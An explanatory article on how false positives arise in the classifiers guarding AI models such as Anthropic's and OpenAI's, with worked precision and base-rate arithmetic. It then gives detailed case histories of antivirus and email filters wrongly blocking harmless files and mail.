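# The cost of false positives in the safeguards around capable AI models

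## What is a false positive in a filter around an AI model?

A false positive in a filter around an AI model is a harmless request that the filter flags as dangerous. AI companies build these filters because many of their strongest models' skills are dual-use, or useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that can find the flaw in a hospital's software can help the person repairing it or the person breaking in. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put separate AI systems around the model to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's. Anthropic tuned these systems to be cautious and told users that the systems would sometimes catch harmless requests. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave a similar warning with its Astra model that September,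 telling users in *Path to Astra* (2026) to expect occasional interruptions to legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### How a classifier decides

Most of these filters are classifiers, which are automated systems, often smaller AI models, that score how likely a request or reply is to be harmful. The company chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags whatever scores above it.

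The score doesn't determine where the threshold should go. One way to choose is for the company to decide how many refusals it will accept and set the threshold to match. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with Anthropic classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For their first comparison, they set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had human testers try to get past the systems.

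A request is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or does not, which gives four outcomes:

| | The filter flags it | The filter lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Correct flag | Miss (false negative) |
| Harmless request | False positive | Correct pass |

Lowering the threshold turns some misses into correct flags and some correct passes into false positives. Raising it does the reverse. Engineers knew this tradeoff from other detectors long before AI chatbots. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) described it for systems that scan network logs for signs of a break-in. At the extreme, a detector that calls every event an intrusion catches all the intrusions but gets every innocent event wrong. To reduce both kinds of error at once, a company needs a classifier that better separates harmful content from harmless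 content.

Retraining a classifier can increase its false positives. After Amazon researchers found a prompting technique that bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

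A flag alone may not harm anyone. Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system's flag rate in "shadow deployment", where a classifier scores real traffic but doesn't affect what users receive. A false positive becomes a mistaken block when the system acts on it and a user loses something as a result, such as an answer, an hour of work or an account.

### Where the filters sit, and what follows a flag

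Classifiers are one safeguard layer among several. Anthropic names four kinds of protection for Fable 5, and OpenAI's arrangements for Astra are much the same:

- The company trains the model itself to refuse certain requests.
- Input classifiers read the request before the model answers, and output classifiers read the answer as the model writes it.
- Access controls determine who may use which version of a model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small group of approved organisations could use it. The usual name for a programme that loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked is trusted access.
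- After the fact, the company searches stored traffic for patterns of misuse. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days for this purpose, and expects the stored data to help it find false positives too.

Any of these layers, including the first, can interfere with harmless work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. OpenAI tested the model without its system-level safeguards, so the result excludes any false positives from the classifiers.

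What the user notices depends on how the company has set the system to respond to a flag. The simplest response is a refusal. With Fable 5, Anthropic instead passes the flagged request to a less capable model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August, and tells the user. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than no answer. That is probably right for most questions, but less so for someone who picked Fable 5 because Opus could not do the job. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, still reroutes flagged requests, though Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the company's statement that users would set off the safeguards less often.

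Astra can also pause because an OpenAI monitor checks its reasoning and actions for unauthorised steps. If the monitor halts a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the work continues. If a customer's own software started the task through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

A false positive can also affect a user's whole account. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, Astra refuses that user a broader range of cybersecurity help, so a wrong assessment can lead to refusals of requests that would go through for anyone else. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* also lists account suspension and, in egregious cases, a report to law enforcement. Human reviewers and automated systems both enforce that policy.

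### False positive rate, precision and base rate

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. A filter can have a very low false positive rate and still have poor precision, because precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful.

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.05% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 95 harmful requests and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95 out of about 595, or 16%.

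If the false positive rate is 0.38% and everything else stays the same, the false flags rise to about 3,800 and precision falls to 2.4%. The filter still leaves more than 99.6% of harmless requests alone, but it raises about 40 false flags for every correct one.

In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

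The 100 harmful requests and the 95% are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The two false positive rates are based on published measurements, but they are stand-ins too. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% as the share of all production traffic that their system flagged, which would include any harmful requests it flagged. If the example used the figure that way, it would have 500 flags in total, 405 of them false, and a precision of 19%. The 0.38% comes from an earlier generation of the same classifiers. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured it as the increase in refusals in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is 19 conversations, few enough that another sample could easily have given a noticeably different rate.

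The base rate matters more than any of this. Here is the precision of the two filters, each still catching 95% of harmful requests, as harmful requests become more common:

| Harmful requests per million | False positive rate 0.05% | False positive rate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 16% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 20% |

Catching more harmful requests barely improves a filter's precision, the share of its flags that are right. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and the false positive rate is 0.05%, catching all 100 instead of 95 raises precision from 16% to 17%. For half of its flags to be right, the filter that catches 95 would need to flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,500.

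Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection. He called the underlying mistake the base-rate fallacy, a term from statistics for judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it detects is. In his example, a medical test is 99% accurate on both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

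He then imagines a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and a detector that never misses an intrusion. If the detector raises one false alarm per 100,000 innocent events, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises one per 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so precision is about 2% and "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concludes that designers should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect, and should not be reassured that only a small share of innocent events set off alarms.

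The same arithmetic applies to AI filters, but the alarms reach a different person. Axelsson's alarms went to a security officer, who could investigate or ignore them. When a classifier blocks a request while the user waits, a false alarm affects the user directly. A precision of 16% doesn't prove that a filter is bad, since the filter in the example stopped 95 of the 100 harmful requests.

### Blocks that the policy intends

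All of these calculations depend on a prior decision about which requests the filter should let through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines false positives as cases "where classifiers fire on out-of-scope content", and false negatives as in-scope content that the classifier misses. Content is in scope if it falls within what the company has chosen to block, regardless of the user's intentions.

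Some honest work lies inside the filter's scope. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. As of August 2026, Anthropic treated virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use, and Fable 5 handed requests in those fields to Opus 5. When a vaccine researcher's request is handed to Opus 5, the researcher loses the better answer, but the classifier has worked as Anthropic intended, so the event is a policy block, not a false positive.

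Anthropic has published its boundaries in more detail for cybersecurity, sorting requests into four categories. Prohibited use includes writing ransomware. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to attack its systems and find weak points. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and analysing logs.

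Anthropic intends its classifiers to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories, though it concedes that security professionals routinely do high-risk work. A penetration tester differs from an attacker in who they are and what they are authorised to do, and the text of a request is poor evidence of either. The classifier therefore blocks the penetration tester too, as the policy intends. A false positive is a block on a request outside those categories, such as a programmer's debugging question that sets off the same classifier.

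Low-risk dual-use requests are harder to classify. Anthropic expects to allow many of them but still blocks a large fraction as part of a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately sets the filter to catch so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls blocks on benign requests in this margin false positives, even though it chose the setting that produces them. That usage seems right, because Anthropic doesn't object to the content of these requests, would prefer to allow them, and blocks them only as a precaution.

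Elsewhere Anthropic uses the term even more broadly. It deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, yet it calls those blocks false positives. By its own definition, many of them were policy blocks. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses, retrained the classifier on them, and found in testing that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Blocking a request to interpret a lab result was therefore policy in June but would be an error in September. The 85% drop combines this change in what Anthropic permits with any gain in the classifier's accuracy.

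The same caution applies to the launch figure for Fable 5, whose safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Five percent is a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Fable 5 figure counts sessions, each of which may hold many requests, and it covers cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, while the older classifiers covered only weapons capable of mass harm. It also includes correct flags and policy blocks as well as false positives, so the average share of sessions with a false positive is below 5%, but the figure gives little indication of how far below.

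A policy block and a mistaken block can look identical to the user, including the on-screen notice, but they have different remedies. A more accurate classifier would let the programmer's debugging question through, but it wouldn't help the vaccine researcher, because even a perfect classifier would block her requests. She needs Anthropic either to narrow the scope of what it blocks or to admit her to a trusted access scheme such as its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards.

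## What happened when antivirus software blocked healthy files?

Antivirus software mistakenly blocked harmless files long before AI companies used classifiers to safeguard their models, and journalists and administrators recorded the worst incidents in detail. An antivirus program compares the files on a computer with signatures, patterns that identify known viruses. When a file matches, the program can raise an alert, stop the file from running, delete it, or move it into quarantine, a locked store from which an administrator can restore it. The program's maker sends out new signatures every day, often several times a day, because a new virus can infect customers' computers until its signature reaches them.

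McAfee in 2010, Sophos in 2012 and Microsoft in 2023 each sent out an antivirus update that flagged healthy files. Each company corrected its update within a day, but customers then spent days, and in at least one place two months, repairing the damage.

### McAfee's update 5958

At 9 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 21 April 2010, McAfee released signature file 5958 to users of VirusScan Enterprise, its antivirus program for businesses. One of the new signatures was for W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files and hides in a computer's memory. The signature did not separate infected files from clean ones, so it also matched the clean version of svchost.exe, which is part of Windows. BetaNews' *One very false positive* explains that Windows runs many of its background services through svchost.exe, including networking and printing, and that viruses often pose as such services.

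The fault mainly hit computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the newest version of XP. VirusScan flagged svchost.exe as containing Wecorl.a, then quarantined or deleted it. According to Microsoft's description, relayed by Newton (2010) in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, some computers kept running without a network connection, while others crashed to a blue screen or shut down when the services that Windows programs use to call one another failed. Restarting did not help, because the faulty signature was still in place and svchost.exe was often missing, so many computers restarted repeatedly.

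McAfee's ePolicy Orchestrator, which large organisations used to manage VirusScan, made this worse. It distributes each new signature file from a central server to every computer in the organisation, and an optional feature called Global Update does this as soon as the server has the file. This speed helps when a new virus is spreading, but on 21 April it carried the faulty signature to thousands of computers before anyone had noticed a problem. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010), a running account for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security problems online, pointed out that administrators could not use the same tool to reverse the damage. The broken computers had lost the network connection it needed to reach them.

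McAfee had removed file 5958 from its corporate download servers by about 2 p.m. Eastern, according to a company statement in Krebs on Security (2010). It released a corrected file, 5959, the same day. The new file protected computers that had not yet installed 5958 but did not repair those that had. In instructions reprinted in ABC13's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010), McAfee told affected customers that they "must still either replace or restore svchost.exe".

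To do that, a technician had to download a repair tool on a working computer, copy it to a portable drive or disc, carry it to each broken computer and run it. If the tool would not run, the technician had to start the computer in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows. USB drives on many of these computers also depended on svchost.exe, so McAfee offered to send the fix on a CD.

Some computers could be repaired without a visit. Corn (2010), in *Update On Campus Antivirus Problems*, told staff at the University of Illinois that many machines would update and repair themselves. One of Bruneau's readers restored some computers remotely with a script that ran at each restart, though this worked only where VirusScan had left svchost.exe in place.

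### How the fault got through testing

On the day of the update, McAfee's spokesman said the new detection had passed the company's quality testing (Prince, 2010, *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*). A day later, Barry McPherson, the executive in charge of customer support, said a recent change to the testing environment had let the faulty file through.

*Follow-up* (Jason, 2010) gives a fuller account. Jason, an IT blogger whose organisation had lost thousands of computers to the fault, attended a question-and-answer session with a McAfee engineer in May. He reports that another engineer, working for a government defence customer, had altered the test environment to match that customer's systems. Nobody had changed it back, and this hid the clash with Service Pack 3. This is one listener's report of a talk, but it fits McPherson's statement and would explain how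 McAfee missed a fault on such a common system. An analyst at Gartner, a research firm, estimated that Service Pack 3 had half of the business market, according to ITBusiness.ca.

If half of business computers ran the vulnerable version of Windows, something must have protected most of those computers. McAfee said that companies were safe if they had left off a setting called "Scan Processes on Enable", which was off by default. The time of day probably helped too, since 9 a.m. in New York is 6 a.m. in California and many West Coast offices had not yet opened.

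McAfee first estimated that the fault had affected less than 0.5% of its corporate customers, counting customer accounts rather than computers. Customers immediately disputed the estimate, and one wrote that the fault had affected more than 400 of the 850 users at his site. CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap* reports that McAfee changed the wording to "a small percentage" within a day.

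### What McAfee's customers lost

*Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System* (Reed, 2010) gives one of the few counts from a named institution. About 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the university's Health System and Medical School went down before IT staff stopped the update remotely. Some departments shared computers or worked on paper, and a spokeswoman said patient care did not suffer. The fault hit about 40% of computers at the University of Kentucky's hospital, where staff also went back to paper, according to Kentucky Kernel's *McAfee update infects hospital computers* (2010).

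About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries, according to a hospital spokeswoman cited in Svensson's *McAfee Antivirus Program Goes Berserk, Freezes PCs*. Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars, and the National Science Foundation's headquarters lost computer access.

*How McAfee turned a Disaster Exercise Into a REAL Learning Experience* (Hale, 2010) is a first-hand account of how the fault interrupted a disaster exercise in north-west Iowa. About three minutes into a simulated bioterrorist attack on a concert, the 911 operator's computer quit, followed by every other computer in the emergency call centre. The exercise team thought someone had added a twist to the scenario. The IT staff suspected a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and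 began an emergency shutdown of the whole city and county network. They took about an hour to trace the problem to McAfee's update. By then the county's emergency medical director was dispatching ambulances by radio.

That shutdown was sensible given what the staff could see. Computers were failing one after another, as they would in a real attack, and VirusScan displayed a message naming a virus. A systems administrator at Illinois State University told Svensson that he, too, had first mistaken the fault for a virus. The false alarm delayed repairs while these organisations diagnosed the fault and, in Iowa, carried out a precautionary shutdown.

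Repairs were slow. A reader from a large East Coast utility said in a comment on Hale's account that his team had contained the fault within 45 minutes but would need much of the night to get the computers working again. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* cites an estimate by the head of Solera Networks, a computer forensics firm, that each computer would take 30 minutes to fix by hand. At that rate, Michigan's 8,000 computers would take 4,000 hours, or about two years' work for one full-time technician. McAfee refused to say how many computers the fault had hit worldwide. Some outsiders guessed as many as 300,000, which would mean 150,000 hours of repairs.

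Lost work probably cost more than the technicians' time. An employee who cannot work for an eight-hour day loses sixteen times as much time as a 30-minute repair takes. An anonymous customer quoted by CRN said that his company of 30,000 people lost its network for a full day, at a cost of about $5 million. Nobody appears to have checked the claim, but about $167 per person is a plausible cost for a lost day of work.

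Some people who searched for help found pages that attackers had planted in the results. These pages promised information about the fault but delivered fake antivirus software. Prince (2010), in *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*, reports that a researcher at the security company ESET found three malicious pages among the top ten results of one search.

McAfee offered to reimburse "reasonable expenses" for repairs, which Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) called an unusual step for a security company. According to Jason, the reimbursement was for home and home-office customers, who could also claim two free years of their subscription. Business customers could get a year's subscription to an automated check of their security settings, with four hours of remote consulting. IEEE Spectrum noted that the offer seemed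 to leave out consequential damages, such as business lost while the computers were down.

McAfee's own loss was modest by comparison. RTTNews' *McAfee Q2 Profit Up 38%, Tops Estimate; Guides Q3* puts the effect on the next quarter's revenue at $6.1 million, not much more than the anonymous customer's estimate of one company's losses in one day. The $6.1 million excludes what McAfee spent on helping customers, but the customers almost certainly bore most of the cost of its mistake.

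### Sophos quarantines its own updater

On 19 September 2012 Sophos, a British antivirus company, released a detection that flagged a wide range of programs merely because they could update themselves. One of them was the updater for Sophos's own antivirus software. Sophos issued a corrected file the same evening, but on many computers the antivirus software had already quarantined the updater needed to download it.

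The repair was harder for business customers, according to a reader cited in The Register's *Sophos antivirus classifies its own update kit as malware* (2012). An administrator could use Sophos's central console to exempt the updater's folder from scanning, which let the corrected file through. But the console couldn't release files from quarantine, so someone had to go to every affected computer. Another reader had about 100 computers, each emailing him a virus alert every ten minutes, or roughly 600 false alarms an hour.

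The harm also depended on how each customer had set the software to handle suspicious files. A commenter on *Sophos detecting itself as SHH/Updater-B* (Liston, 2012) worked at a medical facility that had set Sophos to move or delete them. The software removed the updaters for Adobe Flash, Java and other programs from hundreds of computers. It also deleted a file that the electronic health records program needed to start. The comment is anonymous, though its list of affected programs is specific. If it is accurate, the false positives made the facility less secure as well as less productive, because Flash and Java, which attackers often targeted, could no longer fetch security fixes.

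Recovery was slow in some places. Sophos was still not working on some of Toronto Metropolitan University's computers on 16 November, eight weeks after the fault, according to the university's *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (2012).

Sophos sent customers an update with a detection that matched its own product, and it attributed the fault to an analyst's error. The company had several checks that should have caught the mistake, including a review by colleagues and a false-positive test, but the update passed them all, according to Softpedia's *Sophos Blames Update Incident on Error Made by Analyst, Other Factors*. Sophos said it tested updates against tens of millions of files, according to iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error*.

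### Microsoft Defender deletes shortcuts

One optional rule in Microsoft's security software, Defender, stops macros in Office documents from calling certain Windows functions. Macros are small programs that automate tasks, and attackers use them to run harmful code. On Friday 13 January 2023, after a routine update, the rule began to match Windows shortcuts, the small files behind the icons on the desktop, taskbar and Start menu, and Defender deleted the shortcuts.

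The programs were still installed, but many users could no longer find them, and some programs that relied on a shortcut's location gave errors. According to Microsoft's incident record, which AppRiver (2023) reposted, the fault began at 08:51 UTC and the fix was completed at 18:03 UTC, a little over nine hours later. The fix prevented further deletions but did not restore the shortcuts that had already been deleted.

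*Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) describes Microsoft's recovery procedure. Administrators could run a script that recreated shortcuts for what Microsoft called a significant subset of the affected programs, and they could add other programs to its list by hand. Later versions also looked for lost files in the backup copies that Windows sometimes keeps. Microsoft had released version 5.0 of the script by 23 January, ten days after the nine-hour fault. Recovery was still easier than it had been for McAfee's customers, because the computers were still on the network and administrators could send the script to all of them at once.

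### Why recovery cost more than the flag

Security companies have a good reason to release updates quickly. A manager at Shavlik Technologies, which made software for managing updates, told Prince that customers who wait to install new signatures leave their computers open to the latest viruses. McAfee was responding to a real virus, though ITBusiness.ca describes it as a low threat. But releasing updates quickly also leaves little time to find a mistake before it reaches everyone, which is the argument for releasing them in stages and keeping a way to reverse them.

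McAfee and Sophos tested their updates, but passing those tests did not show that the updates would leave healthy files alone. McAfee's test environment no longer resembled the computers that most customers used, and Sophos's checks missed a file that the company had written itself. Microsoft promised better testing and a change to stop the rule from removing files it was never meant to cover.

A wrong match alone would have done little damage, and in all three incidents the customers who had chosen stricter settings were the most exposed to the mistake. Defender deleted shortcuts only where customers had set the rule to block. In audit mode, which Microsoft recommended as a stopgap, the rule records what it would have blocked and leaves the file alone, much as Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers did in shadow deployment. McAfee's fault did not affect customers who had left the extra scan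 off, and Sophos's fault did its most lasting damage where customers had chosen to move or delete suspicious files.

Recovery was easier if a copy of the file survived and administrators could restore it remotely. McAfee's customers usually had a copy of svchost.exe, in quarantine or elsewhere on the disk, but their computers had lost their network connection. Sophos's customers could reach their computers remotely but could not empty the quarantine from the central console. Defender's customers could also reach their computers, but had to rebuild many of the shortcuts.

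The false positive rate does not reflect any of this. A Windows computer holds many thousands of files, and 5958 became notorious for wrongly flagging one of them, a tiny share of the healthy files. The error did so much harm because Windows could not run properly without that file, and removing it also prevented the usual method of repair.

Most mistaken blocks by AI filters should be easier to reverse than McAfee's error. A refused request leaves the user's files untouched, and a company that runs its classifier on its own servers can withdraw a bad version for everyone at once, which McAfee could not do. Actions with lasting effects, such as suspending an account or stopping an AI agent halfway through changing a customer's files, are closer to the McAfee case. Correcting the classifier would not by itself reopen the account or finish the job, just as installing the corrected update, 5959,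 did not restore svchost.exe.

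## What happened when spam and phishing filters blocked legitimate mail?

Mail filters look for spam (unwanted bulk mail) and phishing (messages from attackers who pose as a trusted sender to steal a password or a payment). When a filter blocks a harmless message, people may take far longer to notice than McAfee's customers, whose computers crashed. Someone waiting for an email can't easily tell whether it was blocked or hasn't been sent.

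Microsoft's mail service quarantined legitimate business mail for a week in February 2026. On 1 January 2010, a badly written rule in SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, began to penalise almost all mail. In the winter of 2004–05, the American internet provider Verizon refused mail from large parts of Europe.

### Microsoft's incident EX1227432

Exchange Online is the email service in Microsoft 365, the subscription through which many organisations also get the chat program Teams. Its filters check the web addresses (URLs) in each message, and Microsoft keeps changing the filter rules because attackers keep changing their links. CX Today's *Microsoft Uncovers Cyber Attack Across 26 Countries* reports that Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, or more than 90 million a day.

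According to Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), an updated URL rule began to flag legitimate addresses at 00:26 UTC on Thursday 5 February. Exchange Online then quarantined the messages that contained them. *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), a news report on the company's preliminary post-incident report, traces the fault to a logic error in heuristic rules for detecting new attempts to steal passwords. A heuristic rule looks for features that phishing links tend to share, so it can catch an address that nobody has reported yet. But an error in its conditions can make it match a whole class of harmless addresses at once, and in this case it matched thousands.

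In September 2025, a fault in Microsoft's filter made it flag URLs that had other URLs nested inside them, Cyber Security News reported. Many harmless links have this structure, such as those that a newsletter service wraps in its own address to count clicks.

In February the mistake also prevented users from opening affected links in Teams messages. Administrators received warnings that someone had clicked a potentially malicious link, and Microsoft later confirmed that those warnings were also false. When Microsoft issued the preliminary report, it had not disclosed how many people the fault affected.

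### Why the repair took a week

IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's status notices in order. The first came at about 15:30 UTC on 5 February, fifteen hours after the fault began. Two hours later, Microsoft had identified the URLs as the problem and added them to its allow list so that the filter would let them through. By early Friday it expected new messages to arrive normally.

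On Saturday, however, Microsoft reported that some customers were still finding new messages in quarantine. An allow list helps only with the addresses on it, which may be why the first repair did not stop the problem. On Monday 9 February, Microsoft found another fault in the unblocking process itself, which it had to fix before releasing the remaining mail. According to the report on Microsoft's preliminary findings, bugs in the company's security signature systems also delayed it in withdrawing the faulty rule.

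Microsoft first confirmed at 00:31 UTC on Thursday 12 February that the incident was no longer trapping new messages. It released the quarantined messages in stages and reviewed a small remainder before finishing. Emptying the whole quarantine would have been quicker but also delivered the real phishing messages in it. Microsoft said the incident ended at 14:00 UTC that day, about seven and a half days after it began, and that users could expect the held messages to have arrived.

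Recovery took a week even though Microsoft ran the faulty filter on its own servers. The company had to withdraw the rule, clear the addresses it had already flagged, and then sort the mail. It had trouble with the first two steps.

Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts* lists comparable Microsoft faults in March, May and September 2025. In February 2025, Proofpoint Essentials, a product from a competing mail security company, quarantined legitimate mail containing certain URLs. According to Excel Micro's *Proofpoint Essentials* (2025), full repair took about 38 hours from the first symptoms.

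### Whether customers could overrule the filter

Many organisations keep their own allow lists of senders they trust. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that administrators added trusted senders to these lists during the incident, but the filter ignored the entries. The article credits this to another news site, WinBuzzer, and Microsoft's status notices mention only Microsoft's own list. The account is still very likely correct, because the article also reports that the trapped messages were labelled "High Confidence Phishing", and Microsoft's standing policy is to disregard most customer exceptions for mail with that label.

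Microsoft quarantines any message that its filter classifies as high-confidence phishing, even if the customer has approved the sender, the sender's domain or the server that sent it. Microsoft calls this policy "secure by default". Office 365 for IT Pros' *EOP Escalates the Fight Against High-Confidence Phish* (2020) reported that Microsoft announced the change in November 2020 and told customers that allow lists were not best practice. Microsoft phased in the change from December, one type of exception at a time.

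Microsoft gives three reasons: it found that customers' lists were too broad and did more harm than good, that people are 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in the junk folder than in quarantine, and that high-confidence phishing verdicts have a low false positive rate. More recent evidence supports the first reason. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft: Exceptions Let Spoofed Email Past Failed Checks*, cites Microsoft's finding that customers' exceptions applied to 63% of the emails that impersonated business services in September 2026.

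On most days the policy probably prevents more harm than it causes. Its weakness is that a low average false positive rate is a poor guide to the week after a bad update. In February the filter misclassified thousands of addresses with high confidence, and customers who knew the mail was genuine had lost their usual way to correct the filter.

Affected organisations still had slower options. An administrator could release messages from quarantine by hand, or report a false positive to Microsoft to create a temporary exception, which lasts 30 days by default. IBTimes UK reports that some organisations sent their mail through other companies' gateways or phoned their partners to ask whether messages had arrived. Unlike McAfee's and Defender's customers, the affected organisations could not have chosen a milder setting beforehand, because nobody can turn off "secure by default".

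### How quarantine differs from a bounce

The sender gets an error notice when a mail server bounces a message, or refuses to deliver it. But a filter quarantines a message after the server has accepted it, so it appears to the sender to have been delivered.

| What happens to the message | What the sender learns | What the recipient learns | Who can rescue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bounces | That delivery failed | Nothing | The sender, by trying another route |
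| It goes to the junk folder | Nothing | That it exists, if they look there | The recipient |
| It goes into quarantine as high-confidence phishing, under Microsoft's default settings | Nothing | Nothing | An administrator |

The last row describes a silent block, which the affected person is not told about. Microsoft hides such messages from ordinary users by default, and its default access policy prevents users from doing anything with them. This protects recipients, who could otherwise recover a genuine invoice from quarantine but could also open a fake one. The junk folder allows both, and Microsoft's figure of 30 times as many clicks gives an idea of the risk.

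Quarantined messages are also deleted after a set period, and nobody can recover them afterward. Microsoft's *Quarantined email messages in EOP and Defender for Office 365* gives a default period of 15 or 30 days, which an administrator can shorten to as little as one day. The February repair finished within the default period, but a customer that kept quarantined mail for only three days could have permanently lost some of it.

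In BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2026), a reader of the German IT blog reported that Exchange Online withheld messages if the sender's display name contained an ampersand inside square brackets, as in "[Muster & Söhne]", the German equivalent of "[Smith & Sons]". The sender got no error and the recipient saw nothing. The reader could reproduce the failure, but learned that the messages were in quarantine only when a service provider told him. This is one person's account, and the trigger differs from the one in EX1227432.

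From 5 November 2026, Microsoft's consumer services, including Outlook and Hotmail, bounced some legitimate business mail, mostly from domains without a DMARC record, which tells other servers how to treat mail that fails checks on its sender. A bounce notice at least gives the sender a reason to act, but Capstone Technologies Group's *Microsoft Email Security Blocks Legitimate Business Mail Unexpectedly* warns that staff may dismiss a notice full of acronyms as a glitch, while the intended recipient never learns that anyone wrote.

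### SpamAssassin's date rule

SpamAssassin runs many tests on each message, adds up the points for the tests that match, and treats the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. A single feature is usually not enough. The standard threshold is 5 points, though each site can choose its own.

One SpamAssassin rule added points to a message's spam score if its date was far in the future. The rule's description, quoted in *revamp DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX rules*, an entry in the project's bug tracker (SpamAssassin Bugzilla), was "The date is grossly in the future." *SpamAssassin Problems* (Steve, 2010), a post on an email delivery blog, acknowledged that such a date is a fair sign of spam. But the rule matched every year from 2010 to 2099, so from 1 January 2010 it added points to correctly dated mail.

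The rule had four possible scores, from about 2.1 to 3.6 points. The score used depended on which other SpamAssassin features a site had switched on. Romero (2010) copied the four scores to a security mailing list in *Y2K10 spamassassin bug, 2010 year mails discared as spam*. The following example shows how a score of 3.2 could affect a shop's harmless message to a customer. The points for the subject line and the image are invented.

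| Feature of the message | Sent on 31 December 2009 | Sent on 1 January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line in capitals | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Large image with little text | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Date "in the future" | 0 | 3.2 |
| Total | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Result at a threshold of 5 | Delivered | Treated as spam |

Adding 3.2 points to every message has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 5 to 1.8. A plain note that scored zero on the other tests still arrived. Harmless messages that already looked slightly odd were at risk, so a site could lose some of its mail while the rest arrived as usual.

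The developers had known about the flaw for more than a year. Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* dates its discovery to November 2008 and the fix to June 2009. In jmason.ie's *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010), the developer responsible says he fixed the development version but forgot to copy the change into the stable version, which ordinary sites ran, and nobody else noticed the omission.

He adds that an automated process had given the rule its high score. Such a process favours rules that match spam but not legitimate mail. In a sample of mail collected before 2010, a rule against dates in 2010 would have looked excellent, because no legitimate message would have had one. Like McAfee's test environment, such a sample did not match the conditions in which the rule would later be used.

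According to *NOTICE* (O'Shea, 2010), the SpamAssassin project released a correction at about 19:00 UTC on 1 January. Administrators could also disable the rule by adding one line to a settings file. But each site had to apply one of these fixes itself, and Romero found that the automatic updater did not always work. Steve expected blocking to continue for weeks, partly because makers of commercial filtering appliances had built SpamAssassin's rules into their products.

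### Verizon refuses mail from Europe

Verizon's blocking was deliberate. On 22 December 2004 it began refusing mail from ranges of internet addresses belonging to British and other European providers, as John Gartner of Wired reported in *Verizon's E-Mail Embargo Enrages* (2005). *Verizon blocks European e-mail* (2005), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that the blocking also covered China and New Zealand. It adds that European providers only partly succeeded in getting exemptions from Verizon, and that people who ran their own mail servers had no chance of getting their mail through.

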